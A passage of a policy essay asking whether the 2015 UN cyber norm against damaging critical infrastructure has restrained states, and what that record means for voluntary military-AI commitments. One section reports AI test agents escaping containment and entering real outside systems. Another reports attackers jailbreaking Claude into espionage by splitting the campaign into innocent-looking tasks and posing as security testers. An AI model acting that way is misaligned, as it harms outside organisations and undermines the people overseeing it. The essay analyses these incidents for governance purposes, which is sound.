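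The American scholars Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett think the restraint comes from practice. Connected networks put rival states in constant contact, so each is always probing, stealing and blocking in search of small gains. By acting and watching the response, they learn how far they can go. Fischerkeller and Harknett call the result "agreed competition", although states have signed no agreement. The idea has influenced American strategy.

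This is consistent with the incident counts, in which spying and minor disruption are common and serious damage is rare. It would also explain why states behave as if the limit were higher than the one norm F sets. Unlawfully impairing a public service for even an evening breaches the norm, but governments respond most strongly to death and lasting destruction.

However, the same counts are equally consistent with poor tools, and Maschmeyer considers the trilemma the more likely explanation. He also warns that if the United States presses its rivals harder, they may accept less control to get bigger effects. Researchers also infer the limit from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. To test the idea, they would need to know the limit in advance and see whether crossing it brought a response that made the other side step back.

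Pre-positioning, or placing hidden access in critical infrastructure, is the nearest thing to a test of whether the United States and China accept a shared limit, and it does not suggest much agreement. At the UN in February 2025, the United States condemned China for pre-positioning around the world. China replied by asking the United States to promise that it had never done the same, according to RUSI's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*. Both governments may tolerate the practice because they both engage in it, or they may have no means of stopping each other. The public American complaint is weak evidence that both sides accept a limit.

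### What is left for the norm to explain?

Timing is the biggest problem for the view that the norm works. If it had changed behaviour, states should have caused fewer blackouts through cyberattacks after 2015 than before. But the first acknowledged blackout from a cyberattack happened on the day in 2015 that the General Assembly endorsed the norms. Players in Schneider's war games were already holding back in 2011, four years before norm F existed, citing the risk of escalation.

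BadRabbit's makers avoided the automatic spread that had made NotPetya so destructive, but they were more likely correcting a technical mistake than responding to international condemnation. They released BadRabbit in October 2017, almost four months before Britain and the United States formally accused Russia over NotPetya, and had apparently begun work on it in September 2016.

The pattern of victims is also evidence against the norm's influence, since the norm should protect Ukraine as much as the United States and clearly has not. Most of the publicly known restraint comes from fear of retaliation, mainly between nuclear powers, and from the limits of cyber tools, mainly in Ukraine.

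Legal categories may have had some influence of their own. In the Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), the American legal scholar Jeff Biller writes that states at war use cyber operations in ways that avoid physical destruction, injury or anything that clearly counts as an attack, which lets them claim that the strictest rules of armed conflict do not apply. He adds that some states like voluntary norms for their flexibility but see legal rules as constraints to avoid. If he is right, states take more care to keep their operations outside the binding rules than outside the voluntary ones.

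The norm may still restrain governments that care about being seen to follow it. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) argues that states feel pressure to conform when a norm comes from a group they identify with. Many Western states, for instance, feel more drawn to norms from the UN than to norms from the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, whose leading members include China and Russia. A legal adviser in one of those Western governments may have stopped an operation against a foreign power company by pointing to norm F, and nobody outside the government would know. That possibility deserves some weight, but it would apply least to the states whose behaviour most needs to change.

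Writing for RUSI, Louise Marie Hurel suggests judging UN diplomacy instead by whether it creates agreed language that others can refer to later. In her view the norms have succeeded at that, since France and Czechia have both cited them when accusing other states. This is an achievement, but states can cite the norms in their complaints even if the norms have restrained no one.

### The promise China kept for a while

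The September 2015 accord between China and the United States on trade secrets is the best-documented case of behaviour changing after a non-binding promise. It used the same verbs as norm F, "conduct or knowingly support". ORF America's *In Cyberspace, Actions—Not Words—Define Norms* notes that Presidents Obama and Xi endorsed the UN experts' 2015 report at the same meeting. G20 leaders adopted a similar commitment on commercial theft that November.

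In June 2016, FireEye reported a steep fall in monthly break-ins by 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. It had recorded 262 break-ins by these groups since early 2013, including 182 on networks in the United States. From September 2015 to June 2016, it saw only 13 of the groups breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan.

But the decline had begun in mid-2014, soon after the United States indicted five Chinese officers and more than a year before the promise. American companies and officials were also exposing Chinese operations more often, and Xi's military reforms and fight against corruption made it riskier for officers to steal secrets on the side for a friendly company. FireEye attributed the decline to a combination of Chinese reforms, public exposure and American pressure.

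The figures are also an imperfect measure of compliance. FireEye could see only the networks it had access to, so if the hackers had become fewer but stealthier, they would have appeared to have stopped. It also counted break-ins, while the promise covered only theft for commercial gain, not ordinary spying. China could therefore have kept the promise without reducing its break-ins, or broken it with a few carefully chosen thefts.

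The improvement did not last. In November 2018 a senior official at the National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The next month American prosecutors charged two men with working alongside China's Ministry of State Security to break into companies that run other firms' computer systems. China denied wrongdoing. ORF America concludes that the ban did not succeed as a norm in the long term.

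Even so, the accord probably did more to restrain hacking than norm F has. It had two parties, covered one kind of act and was agreed by the leaders under the threat of American sanctions. The victims were companies that could hire investigators. Norm F has none of these advantages when the offence is covert access to a water utility. China had made its promise to avoid sanctions, so it had less reason to keep it as relations between the two countries worsened and tariffs replaced that threat.

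### Could a taboo still form?

A norm that is weak now might grow stronger later, as older norms against particular weapons did. In 2015 the American analyst Brian Mazanec compared cyber weapons with chemical weapons, aerial bombing and nuclear weapons. He doubted that a norm restraining cyber warfare would take hold soon, mainly because the most powerful states expected to gain from using cyber weapons.

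The history of chemical weapons is the most encouraging. States agreed in 1899 not to use shells that spread poison gas, but by 1915 Germany and its enemies were gassing each other's troops. The suffering was terrible and plain to see, and gas proved less decisive than generals had hoped. States banned the use of chemical weapons in 1925 and the weapons themselves in the 1990s. Some states have broken these rules since, but they usually deny it.

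Early limits on bombing did not hold. In 1899 states also agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons, but they lost interest in it as aircraft became useful. When war broke out in 1939, Britain, France and Germany accepted President Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb civilians in undefended cities, but within about a year Britain and Germany were bombing each other's cities. States did not agree on firmer legal limits until 1977.

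The nuclear taboo developed after nuclear weapons had killed well over 100,000 people, and any use of them would clearly violate it. Cyberattacks have not caused comparable horror, and no clear line separates those that are forbidden from those that are not. They are more like early aerial bombing, because governments still hope the technology will become more useful and do not want to be the first to give it up.

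Public opinion is not pushing towards a taboo either. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) reports a January 2023 survey in which 1,046 American adults judged hypothetical military strikes. The expected civilian deaths, chance of success and weapon were varied at random to separate the effect of each. Expected civilian deaths affected their judgments most. But with deaths and effectiveness held equal, respondents liked cyberattacks best, followed by conventional strikes, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear weapons.

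A taboo is unlikely to form against a weapon that people prefer to ordinary bombs. Respondents may have thought of cyberattacks as bloodless, as most have been. However, norm F covers cyberattacks on particular targets rather than cyberattacks in general, and someone might approve of a cyberattack on a missile base but be appalled by one on a maternity ward. A taboo on cyberattacks against hospitals therefore seems more achievable than one on all cyberattacks, since the victims are easy to picture, there is now evidence that patients die, and states have already singled out health care for protection.

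Defenders of the norms reply that ten years is too short to judge, and the history of nuclear weapons lends them some support. In 1955, ten years after Hiroshima, President Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". The taboo against using them has nonetheless lasted.

*Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (Hollis and Finnemore, 2017) gives the reply a firmer basis by treating norms as continuing processes. People go on arguing about what a norm means and whom it binds, and it grows stronger or weaker as they use it. On this view, the 2015 text began a process that is still under way, so asking whether it has "worked" is somewhat premature.

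But if norms are processes, we can ask whether this one is getting stronger, and ten years is long enough to look for early signs. These might include a government giving up access it could have kept, an accused state defending its conduct by the terms of norm F, or accusers naming the norm and explaining how an attack broke it. So far, accusers have come to cite the UN norms more often, but they rarely cite norm F itself, and the main suspects still answer with denials. The case for patience also assumes that time favours restraint, but states are making a habit of pre-positioning in these same years, and a practice that goes unpenalised for long enough can become what everyone expects.

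## Which parts of the cyber record apply to AI?

A voluntary norm on AI could cover several kinds of conduct, and the cyber record is a better guide to some than to others. Governments could agree not to use AI to attack one another's infrastructure, or not to let AI make certain military decisions, such as which building to bomb. They could also agree to limit who holds dangerous models, meaning AI systems that could do grave harm if someone misused them or lost control of them.

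The table compares these cases with ordinary cyber operations on features that affect how well a norm can work.

| Feature | Cyber operations | Using AI to attack infrastructure | Letting AI take military decisions | Holding a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual use | High; security testers use similar tools | High; testers use the same AI tools | High; similar software sorts data for civilians | Very high; the same model writes software and helps scientists |
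| Can outsiders see who has the capability? | Hardly | Hardly | Partly; armies announce systems but hide how they perform | Partly; a data centre is visible, but a model's abilities are not |
| Can outsiders see the effects? | A blackout, yes; hidden access, no | A blackout, yes; the AI's part in it, often not | A strike, yes; the AI's part in it, usually not | No effects until someone uses the model or it escapes control |
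| Capable actors | Many states and criminal gangs | More, including people with little skill | A growing number of armed forces | A few companies for the strongest models; many more for free ones |
| Private ownership | Most targets and some tools | Most targets and most models | Companies build the systems and armies use them | Mostly private |
| Ease of copying | Easy | Easy | Easy for software, harder for sensors and weapons | Easy for anyone who has the files, though training a model is hard |

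Using AI to attack infrastructure is a cyber operation, and norm F covers harmful ICT activity by any method. A state that unlawfully blacks out a city breaches the norm whether the commands come from an officer or from an AI agent, a model that plans and carries out a series of steps by itself. Military lawyers take a similar view of the law of armed conflict. The Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025) describes a panel of experts who thought that AI's involvement might make no legal difference, because whether an operation counts as an attack depends on its consequences.

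A separate norm against AI-enabled attacks would therefore add little, and it would be harder to apply because an accuser would have to prove the AI's role as well as the attacker's identity. If Eastmere's breakers open, the whole city sees the blackout, but the company's engineers may never learn whether a person or a program decided when to open them. In the Polish case, CERT Polska concluded that a language model had probably written most of one wiper, but that did not show whether AI had helped to choose the targets.

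### Who decided on the strike?

AI's part in a military decision is even harder to see. Sullivan (2026) writes in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* that AI tools helped Israel's armed forces go from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day. Outsiders can see a bombed building, but they can't tell whether software proposed it as a target or how carefully an officer checked the proposal. Sullivan, who teaches law at the US Military Academy, writes that secrecy also makes it impossible to establish how accurate the tools are.

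He adds that such tools can increase civilian deaths without any breach of the law. Armies weigh civilian harm against military advantage for each strike separately, so if software finds more lawful targets, more civilians may die in total.

It is also unclear what counts as letting AI decide. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* stresses that governments need to understand how AI affects every system connected to the command of nuclear weapons. A president might personally give the order after software had chosen which warnings to display. Advising is then about as hard to distinguish from deciding as spying is from pre-positioning, and it is just as hard for outsiders to tell which has occurred.

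Governments are more open about having military AI than about having hacking tools, because a power company that learns an intruder has access to its systems can shut the intruder out. The Pentagon's AI strategy, which Sullivan quotes, describes a race in which "speed wins". But some details are in classified annexes, so a rival can learn that the United States wants the technology without learning what the systems do.

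### Deeks's forecast

Deeks, an American law professor and former White House lawyer, argued in *National Security AI and the Hurdles to International Regulation* (2023) that rules for national security AI would probably develop like the rules for hostile cyber operations. Deeks called approaches based on the nuclear analogy "deeply flawed", though nuclear treaties are a tempting model for AI because rivals managed to agree on them.

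In *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), a podcast interview about her book, Deeks contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are hard to make, governments build them, they have no civilian use, and inspectors can count them. She says AI is nearly the opposite on each point. She also thinks the states that matter most, including the permanent members of the UN Security Council, Israel, Iran and North Korea, trust one another too little to accept serious limits.

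From this Deeks made several predictions:

- States would find it very hard to agree globally on acceptable uses of AI unless an international crisis pushed them to.
- Close allies would make modest progress in small groups.
- Governments would do much of the work at home, by setting rules for their own systems.
- They would use spying, covert action, sanctions and prosecutions to slow down rivals that they thought were misusing AI.

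Her first prediction has held up. Sullivan wrote in March 2026 that even modest international attempts to legally limit military AI "appear dead on arrival". The Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026), an account of that year's conference at the NATO-accredited cyber centre in Estonia, calls broad reform of the treaties on armed conflict "unrealistic for the time being". For now the law has to develop through military guidance, national legislation and governments' published legal positions, as it has for cyber operations. States also discuss ICT, AI and autonomous weapons in separate forums that sometimes cover the same technology.

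Three years is a short test, however. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not open for signature until 1968, 23 years after Hiroshima. An observer in 1948 could have made an equally gloomy forecast about nuclear arms and seemed right for a long time.

Her prediction about domestic rules looks weaker. She expected like-minded states to develop AI in line with their own values, but Sullivan sees little willingness to restrain the armed forces through domestic law. Sullivan reports that the Pentagon, in its strategy, tells officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than using AI that does not fully behave as intended. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled the AI company Anthropic a national security risk because of the limits the company had placed on military use of its model, Claude. Less than a day later, American forces reportedly used Claude in the opening operations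 against Iran.

That dispute has no close parallel in the cyber record. Intelligence agencies usually write their own hacking tools or buy them from contractors, who have little say over the targets. An AI company can write limits into its contract, but a government may punish it for doing so or turn to a competitor. Sullivan notes that in 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, so it did not depend on any one of them.

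States racing to develop AI may also have less reason to accept limits than they did with nuclear weapons or hacking. As War on the Rocks points out, some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting that the other could destroy it. A state that hopes AI will give it a lasting monopoly on power has no such reason to accept parity with its rivals.

### Chips as something to count

Deeks's description fits AI software better than it fits the industry that produces the strongest models. A hacker's tools can fit on a laptop, but training a leading AI model takes many thousands of specialised chips, which few factories can make, in data centres that use as much electricity as a town. Only a handful of companies can afford this, and inspectors could count their chips even if they could not count the models.

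NIPP, an American policy institute, argues that counting and capping does not suit AI, because AI is a general-purpose technology and states are really competing over industrial inputs. This is a good objection to a treaty that would limit models the way arms treaties limit missiles. But chips are one of those inputs, and they are physical objects that someone has to make, ship and power.

Computing power may limit the use of the strongest models as well as their creation. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, notes that most automated hacking tools used to need little computing power, whereas the most powerful AI increasingly needs a lot just to run. A thief who copied such a model would still need expensive hardware to make full use of it. But the report says this cost could help attackers. A company like Eastmere would have to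 pay to examine every computer it owns, while an intruder could spend the same money on a few promising ones.

Counting chips also shows only what a state could do, because the same data centre can train a system that designs medicines and one that breaks into power grids. Arms inspectors once faced a similar problem with two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* reports that the missiles had an identical first stage, although a 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell the missiles apart by physical measurement, but no instrument can measure what a model will do in a war.

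Inspectors could test the model itself, but only if its owner gave them access. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose research is cited in War on the Rocks, argue that arms control is rare because a state needs to see enough of its rival's programme to trust an agreement, but what it sees may also help it gain an advantage. The danger is greater with a model than with a missile, because an inspector who copies the model's files has the capability itself.

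### What a provider can see

Many customers use AI models over the internet, on computers the developer runs, so the developer can watch for misuse. No one was in a similar position to watch the hackers who broke into the networks of Ukraine's power companies.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) shows how useful it can be for an AI company to monitor the use of its own models. In mid-September 2025 the company noticed suspicious use of Claude and traced it to a group that it says was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broken into a handful of them. Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the campaign, banned the accounts it found and warned affected organisations.

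Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. The model mapped networks, found weaknesses, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to breaking in. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and its human operator for two to ten minutes. Some of Claude's results were made up, such as reports of passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check them.

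This was spying, which norm F would not cover, but the kind of evidence the company had matters more for the norm. Investigators had to infer Volt Typhoon's purpose from what the hackers did and did not take. A provider can read the instructions an operator gives a model. If someone told Claude to find a way to shut down Eastmere's substations next winter, the company would have direct evidence of pre-positioning.

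In practice, intruders lie to the model too. The operators in this case claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences, and they divided the campaign into small tasks that each looked innocent. Anthropic detected the campaign from its sustained activity, after some of the break-ins had succeeded. It could see only the use of its own model. It also did not explain how it had linked the group to China, so other governments have to accept that link without seeing the evidence, as they do when a state relies on secret intelligence.

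### Open models and the attacks of autumn 2026

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. The developer then cannot see what users do with it, ban them or take back their copies.

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to freely available attack software, combined with "cheap, capable open models" or with access to hosted models that criminals resell illegally. Reselling also weakens providers' oversight, because a provider that bans a reseller's account may never learn who the reseller's customers were.

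The popular program ARTEX shows how little withdrawing a tool achieves. It uses a language model to carry out the stages of a break-in, and its developer published it in July 2026 for security testers. The code was removed from GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse. According to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet between June and late November, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. Some of the panels belonged to researchers and legitimate testers. According to an FBI alert reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), modified and archived copies remain available, as does a commercial version, and people with minimal expertise can use the program against many targets at once.

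Microsoft said in October that a group aligned with the Chinese state had also used ARTEX to reach customers of the software company ConnectWise. The Hacker News reported that in several cases the group gained privileged access to an organisation's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting it.

The attackers who blacked out part of western Ukraine in 2015 needed 19 months to prepare, but the comparison makes AI look more capable than it is, because entering a cloud account is much easier than learning how a power company's control room works. The NCSC said that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that AI tools let a typical attacker work faster and more persistently at a lower price, but gave them no new abilities. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* likewise argues that AI makes cyber operations more efficient without making them more effective.

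That is right on the public evidence so far, but it may change. AI's speed and persistence are useful for studying unfamiliar equipment, and the difficulty of that work has been one of the grid's main protections. The NCSC also found current AI attacks easy to detect, but warned that later tools might be stealthier.

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public warning of 5 December, says that attackers have used AI in campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October. ("Super intelligence" is the American government's current term for AI.) Attackers have used ARTEX to target energy and health care, among other sectors, since August, according to Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*.

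The warning is weaker evidence of danger to public services than it may sound. The sectors include government and law enforcement, and the activity the FBI describes ranges from scouting networks to stealing data. The warning reports no blackouts or hospital closures and names no victims or culprits. CISA said it had responded to "numerous" incidents but gave no count and did not separate attempts from successful break-ins. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) forecasts AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years.

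None of these cases is a clear breach of norm F, since nobody has shown that a state used AI to damage or impair a public service. But they do limit the reply about chips and companies, which holds for the strongest models because only a few firms can train them and outsiders can mostly reach them only through those firms. The reply fails for weaker models that can still help with a break-in, because anyone can already download them. Open-weight models have also tended to catch up with the leading hosted models within months. A norm on holding dangerous models would therefore have to take effect before developers released open-weight models of similar ability. After that, governments would again have to judge what people do with the models, as they do with hacking tools.

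### When no person chose the target

In all the attacks so far, people told the AI where to go. In 2026 AI companies also disclosed intrusions that nobody had planned.

In July an OpenAI test agent escaped its restricted test environment and entered the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a blog post for the security company Sophos, McKerchar treats this more as a failure of containment than as a story about an attacker. Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests and found that, in three of the 141,006 runs where Claude could have reached the internet, a model had entered the real systems of an outside organisation, a different one each time. The company later disclosed a fourth incident.

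In the first three, Claude was doing a security exercise that required it to break into a computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment left them online. The company judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

Norm F does not apply to these incidents, because private companies ran the tests and no state directed them. A case in Britain comes closer, because the tester was a government body, the UK AI Security Institute. During its test, a Claude model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that, unlike in Anthropic's own incidents, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. The institute said no harm resulted, so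 this did not breach norm F either. But it shows that a state can carry out a hostile act online that no official ordered.

Suppose a foreign intelligence service tells an AI agent to disrupt communications at an army base. Nobody in the service mentions the city of Eastmere, but the agent discovers that the base gets its electricity from a substation there. It opens the substation's breakers, which cuts power to half the city.

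A state that uses AI to carry out an operation has still "conducted" it. A machine cannot take the blame. The Lieber Institute's panel thought the more a state relies on AI, the more responsibility it has to make sure the law is respected.

It is much harder to say whether the service damaged or impaired infrastructure "intentionally". The agent selected the substation on purpose, but norm F is about what states intend, and the officers had no substation in mind. On a narrow reading, they intended only to silence the base. On the wider reading that suits WannaCry, people also intend whatever they know is practically certain to happen. Even that doesn't settle this case, because an agent picks one route out of many, and its operators may know that it could attack a power company without being anywhere near certain that it will.

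AI agents therefore create a gap in the norm that worms did not. To close it, states would have to accept that recklessness is enough for a breach. A government would then breach the norm if it released an agent knowing there was a serious risk to infrastructure and did too little to prevent harm. The text of norm F does not go that far. Eastmere's government would do better to rely on the word "impairs", which on one reading also covers accidental interruptions.

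It could also cite the UN experts' 2021 guidance, under which governments should review and oversee any operation that might affect another country's infrastructure. That would shift the argument from what the agent was trying to do to what its operators did beforehand. The operators could have barred the agent from civilian networks, tested whether it obeyed, and required an officer's approval before it changed anything.

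The word "knowingly" raises a different problem. In norm F, it applies to a state that supports someone else's attack. A government might give a friendly group of hackers an AI agent and computing power without discussing targets. The government has an easy defence if "knowingly" means knowing about the particular attack, but almost no defence if it is enough to know that the group will use the agent against foreign networks. The second reading is better, because under the first a sponsor could protect itself by asking no questions.

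A company's accident falls outside norm C, because no state has committed an internationally wrongful act, and even the company may not know about the accident at the time. Anthropic found its first three incidents only by reviewing old records. Norm H, on requests for help, refers to "malicious" acts, a word that poorly describes a test that went wrong. But the victim needs the same help from the country where the agent is running, and governments could agree to answer such requests whatever the motive.

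The disclosures also give guilty states a new excuse. A government caught in Eastmere's network could say that its AI agent had acted outside its instructions, and after 2026 that would be believable. The agent's records could help test the claim, because they may show what its operators told it to do and what it did next. Anthropic has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to such records to investigate the company's incidents. An intelligence service could prove an accident to its victim in the same way, but only by revealing how it runs its operations, which few would agree to do.

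## Do today's voluntary AI commitments share the weaknesses of the cyber norms?

Since 2023 governments have made several voluntary promises about AI itself, most of them about its use by armed forces. The promises are too new for anyone to judge them by results. But the record since 2015 shows where such promises tend to fail, and anyone can check a new text for the same faults on the day states adopt it. Five questions cover most of what went wrong with the cyber norms:

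- Does the promise define what states must not do? Norm F applies only to attacks that break international law, and states disagree about what the law forbids.
- Can an outsider see a breach? A whole city notices a blackout, but Volt Typhoon stayed inside some American networks for at least five years.
- Does the promise cover preparation as well as use? Norm F does not clearly cover an intruder who can open a power company's breakers but leaves them alone.
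- Does it make a state answer for private actors it tolerates? Norm C leaves out ordinary criminals such as the gang behind the Colonial Pipeline shutdown.
- Does anything follow a breach? Victims of cyberattacks have had to arrange any penalty themselves, often years later.

### Who has promised what?

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in The Hague in February 2023. Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* reported that 47 states had endorsed it by that November. China and Russia were not among them. Under the declaration's ten measures, states should review the legality of their military AI, test it rigorously, train the people who use it, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

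The Hague also hosted the first of three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. The second, in Seoul, led to a "Blueprint for Action" (REAIM, 2024), which calls it "especially crucial" to keep humans in control of every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. The third took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, five months later than planned, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute.

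The A Coruña document, "Pathways to Action", has drawn fewer endorsements than the documents from the earlier summits in The Hague and Seoul. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit signed it there, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The host government's list of endorsers, REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has since grown to 45. It includes Britain, France and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons, but not the United States, China, Russia, India or Israel. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research school, counts more than 50 endorsers for the Hague document and more than 60 for Seoul's. At least one of the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, backed each of those earlier documents.

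Finnemore and Sikkink argue that norms rarely reach a tipping point before a third of the world's states have adopted them, or about 64 of the UN's 193 members. Support for the Seoul text came close, but support for its 2026 successor is well short. States that did not endorse the 2026 document have not withdrawn their support for the earlier ones, so the fall may partly reflect fatigue with summit documents. It is more damaging that both China and the United States are absent, because a norm on military AI can achieve little without the countries that lead in the technology.

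Those two governments have discussed AI directly. In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. Days later, on the morning of his summit with President Xi, President Trump wrote of AI that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Justice Department).

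The summit nevertheless produced two modest steps. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists both under its seventh item, an AI dialogue, with its next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

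### How the promises compare with norm F

| Commitment | Defines the forbidden act? | Can outsiders see a breach? | Covers preparation? | Covers private actors? | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm F, 2015 | Partly | Damage, usually; hidden access, rarely | No | Only if a state knowingly supports them | None |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | No; lists good practices | Rarely | Yes, but asks only for care | No | None |
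| REAIM Pathways to Action, 2026 | No; lists good practices | Rarely | Yes, but asks only for care | Encourages contact with industry | None |
| US-China incident channel, September 2026 | No published definition of an incident | Not if a government stays silent | Unclear | Apparently, since companies own most of the models | None published |
| US-China understanding on military decisions, November 2026 | Bessent's wording varies | Rarely | No | No | None known |

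The two military declarations are vaguer than norm F. Norm F has qualifiers, but it names a specific act that states should not commit, which is damaging critical infrastructure. The declarations mainly describe how a careful army would behave. In the 2026 text, REAIM invites states to "consider" risk assessments and to keep a degree of human involvement "appropriate" to the circumstances. An army whose officers spend a few seconds approving each target that software proposes could claim to meet that standard. Neither declaration singles out power grids or hospitals for protection.

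The November understanding is closer to a prohibition, but Bessent described it in several ways. He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human.

The differences would matter in the case of Eastmere, an invented city that loses power when an AI agent carries out an order to disrupt an army base. The attacker would break the understanding under Bessent's broadest version, because no person decided to open the breakers, but not under the version about launching operations, because an officer launched this one. The attacker could also argue that an evening's blackout is not a "major" action.

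### Records that stay at home

Outsiders would find a breach of these commitments as hard to detect as hidden access to a network. Under the 2023 declaration, a state's own defence staff should be able to audit its military AI. Under the 2026 text, governments should keep audit trails, report incidents and review operations afterwards. These records could show whether an officer or a program chose Eastmere's substation, which investigators could not learn from the substation itself, but the attacker would hold the records. Governments would share information about their policies only "where consistent with national security", and REAIM suggests visits to one another's facilities on the same condition.

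The incident channel has a similar weakness. In November Bessent said each side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. If one government decided an incident was not serious enough to report, the other might never find out about it.

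### Careful preparation

The military declarations address preparation better than norm F does, at least on paper, because they cover AI systems from design to retirement. However, their guidance on how an army should prepare doesn't restrict the operations it prepares for. A state could build a replica of Eastmere's control room, test an AI agent on it for a year, train the operators and document everything. It would then have followed most of the recommendations more closely than a state that released the agent untested.

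Such testing is useful because a well-tested agent is less likely to attack a hospital by mistake. But it does not stop operators from deliberately using the agent to black out a city.

The declarations also cover only armed forces or the "military domain", which may exclude intelligence agencies. The FSB, which governments blame for the Polish attack, is a security service. Russia has endorsed neither declaration, but countries that have also run civilian agencies that break into foreign networks. Norm F avoids this gap because it covers whatever a state does through any of its agencies.

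### Companies and open models

The 2024 Blueprint has the closest parallel to norm C on private actors. Under it, states should keep "irresponsible actors" from acquiring harmful military AI, without limiting fair access to AI for other purposes. The 2026 text does not repeat this and mostly encourages governments to talk to industry and "raise awareness" of the principles. A government could therefore endorse it and do nothing about a developer who publishes a hacking tool such as ARTEX.

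UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* proposes voluntary guidelines for companies, because their choices about design, data and testing affect how reliable and accountable a military system is. The guidelines may improve those choices, but they would not make a government answer for a company that ignored them.

Many governments would resist a stronger rule because they want access to the technology. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Pakistan warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", Roytburg reports. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, gave the council a practical reason to keep open models available. When an OpenAI agent broke into his company's systems that summer, his staff tried to use closed American models for defense, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, so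 they used an open Chinese model instead. A norm that held states responsible for every capable model released on their territory could therefore deprive some defenders, as well as attackers, of models they use.

### The case for making the promises anyway

*From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026), a study for UNIDIR, draws lessons from the ICT talks for future talks on military AI. It highlights convergence, cooperation, accountability and confidence-building. Confidence-building, which includes routine contact that makes misunderstandings less likely, is probably the easiest of these to carry over. Rivals can exchange contact details without agreeing on what the law forbids, and the UN already runs a directory of cyber contacts.

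The US-China channel could also fill a gap in norm H. The norm is about malicious acts, but a channel for AI "incidents" could cover accidents too. If an American company's agent accidentally entered a Chinese hospital's network, a quick warning could help the hospital contain the agent and keep China from mistaking the intrusion for a military operation.

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis arrives. The US experience with Russia supports this argument, but also shows how such a habit can end. The two countries' cooperation on ransomware gangs lasted only months before Russia invaded Ukraine. A channel that closes whenever relations collapse is unavailable when it is most useful. Such closures are not inevitable, since Washington and Moscow kept their 1963 nuclear hotline through the rest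 of the Cold War.

China and the United States could protect the AI channel by limiting it to narrow technical work and keeping it separate from their wider disputes. According to Xinhua, they also plan a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, and that military contact might carry the more sensitive messages. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found China's statement on the summit short on detail.

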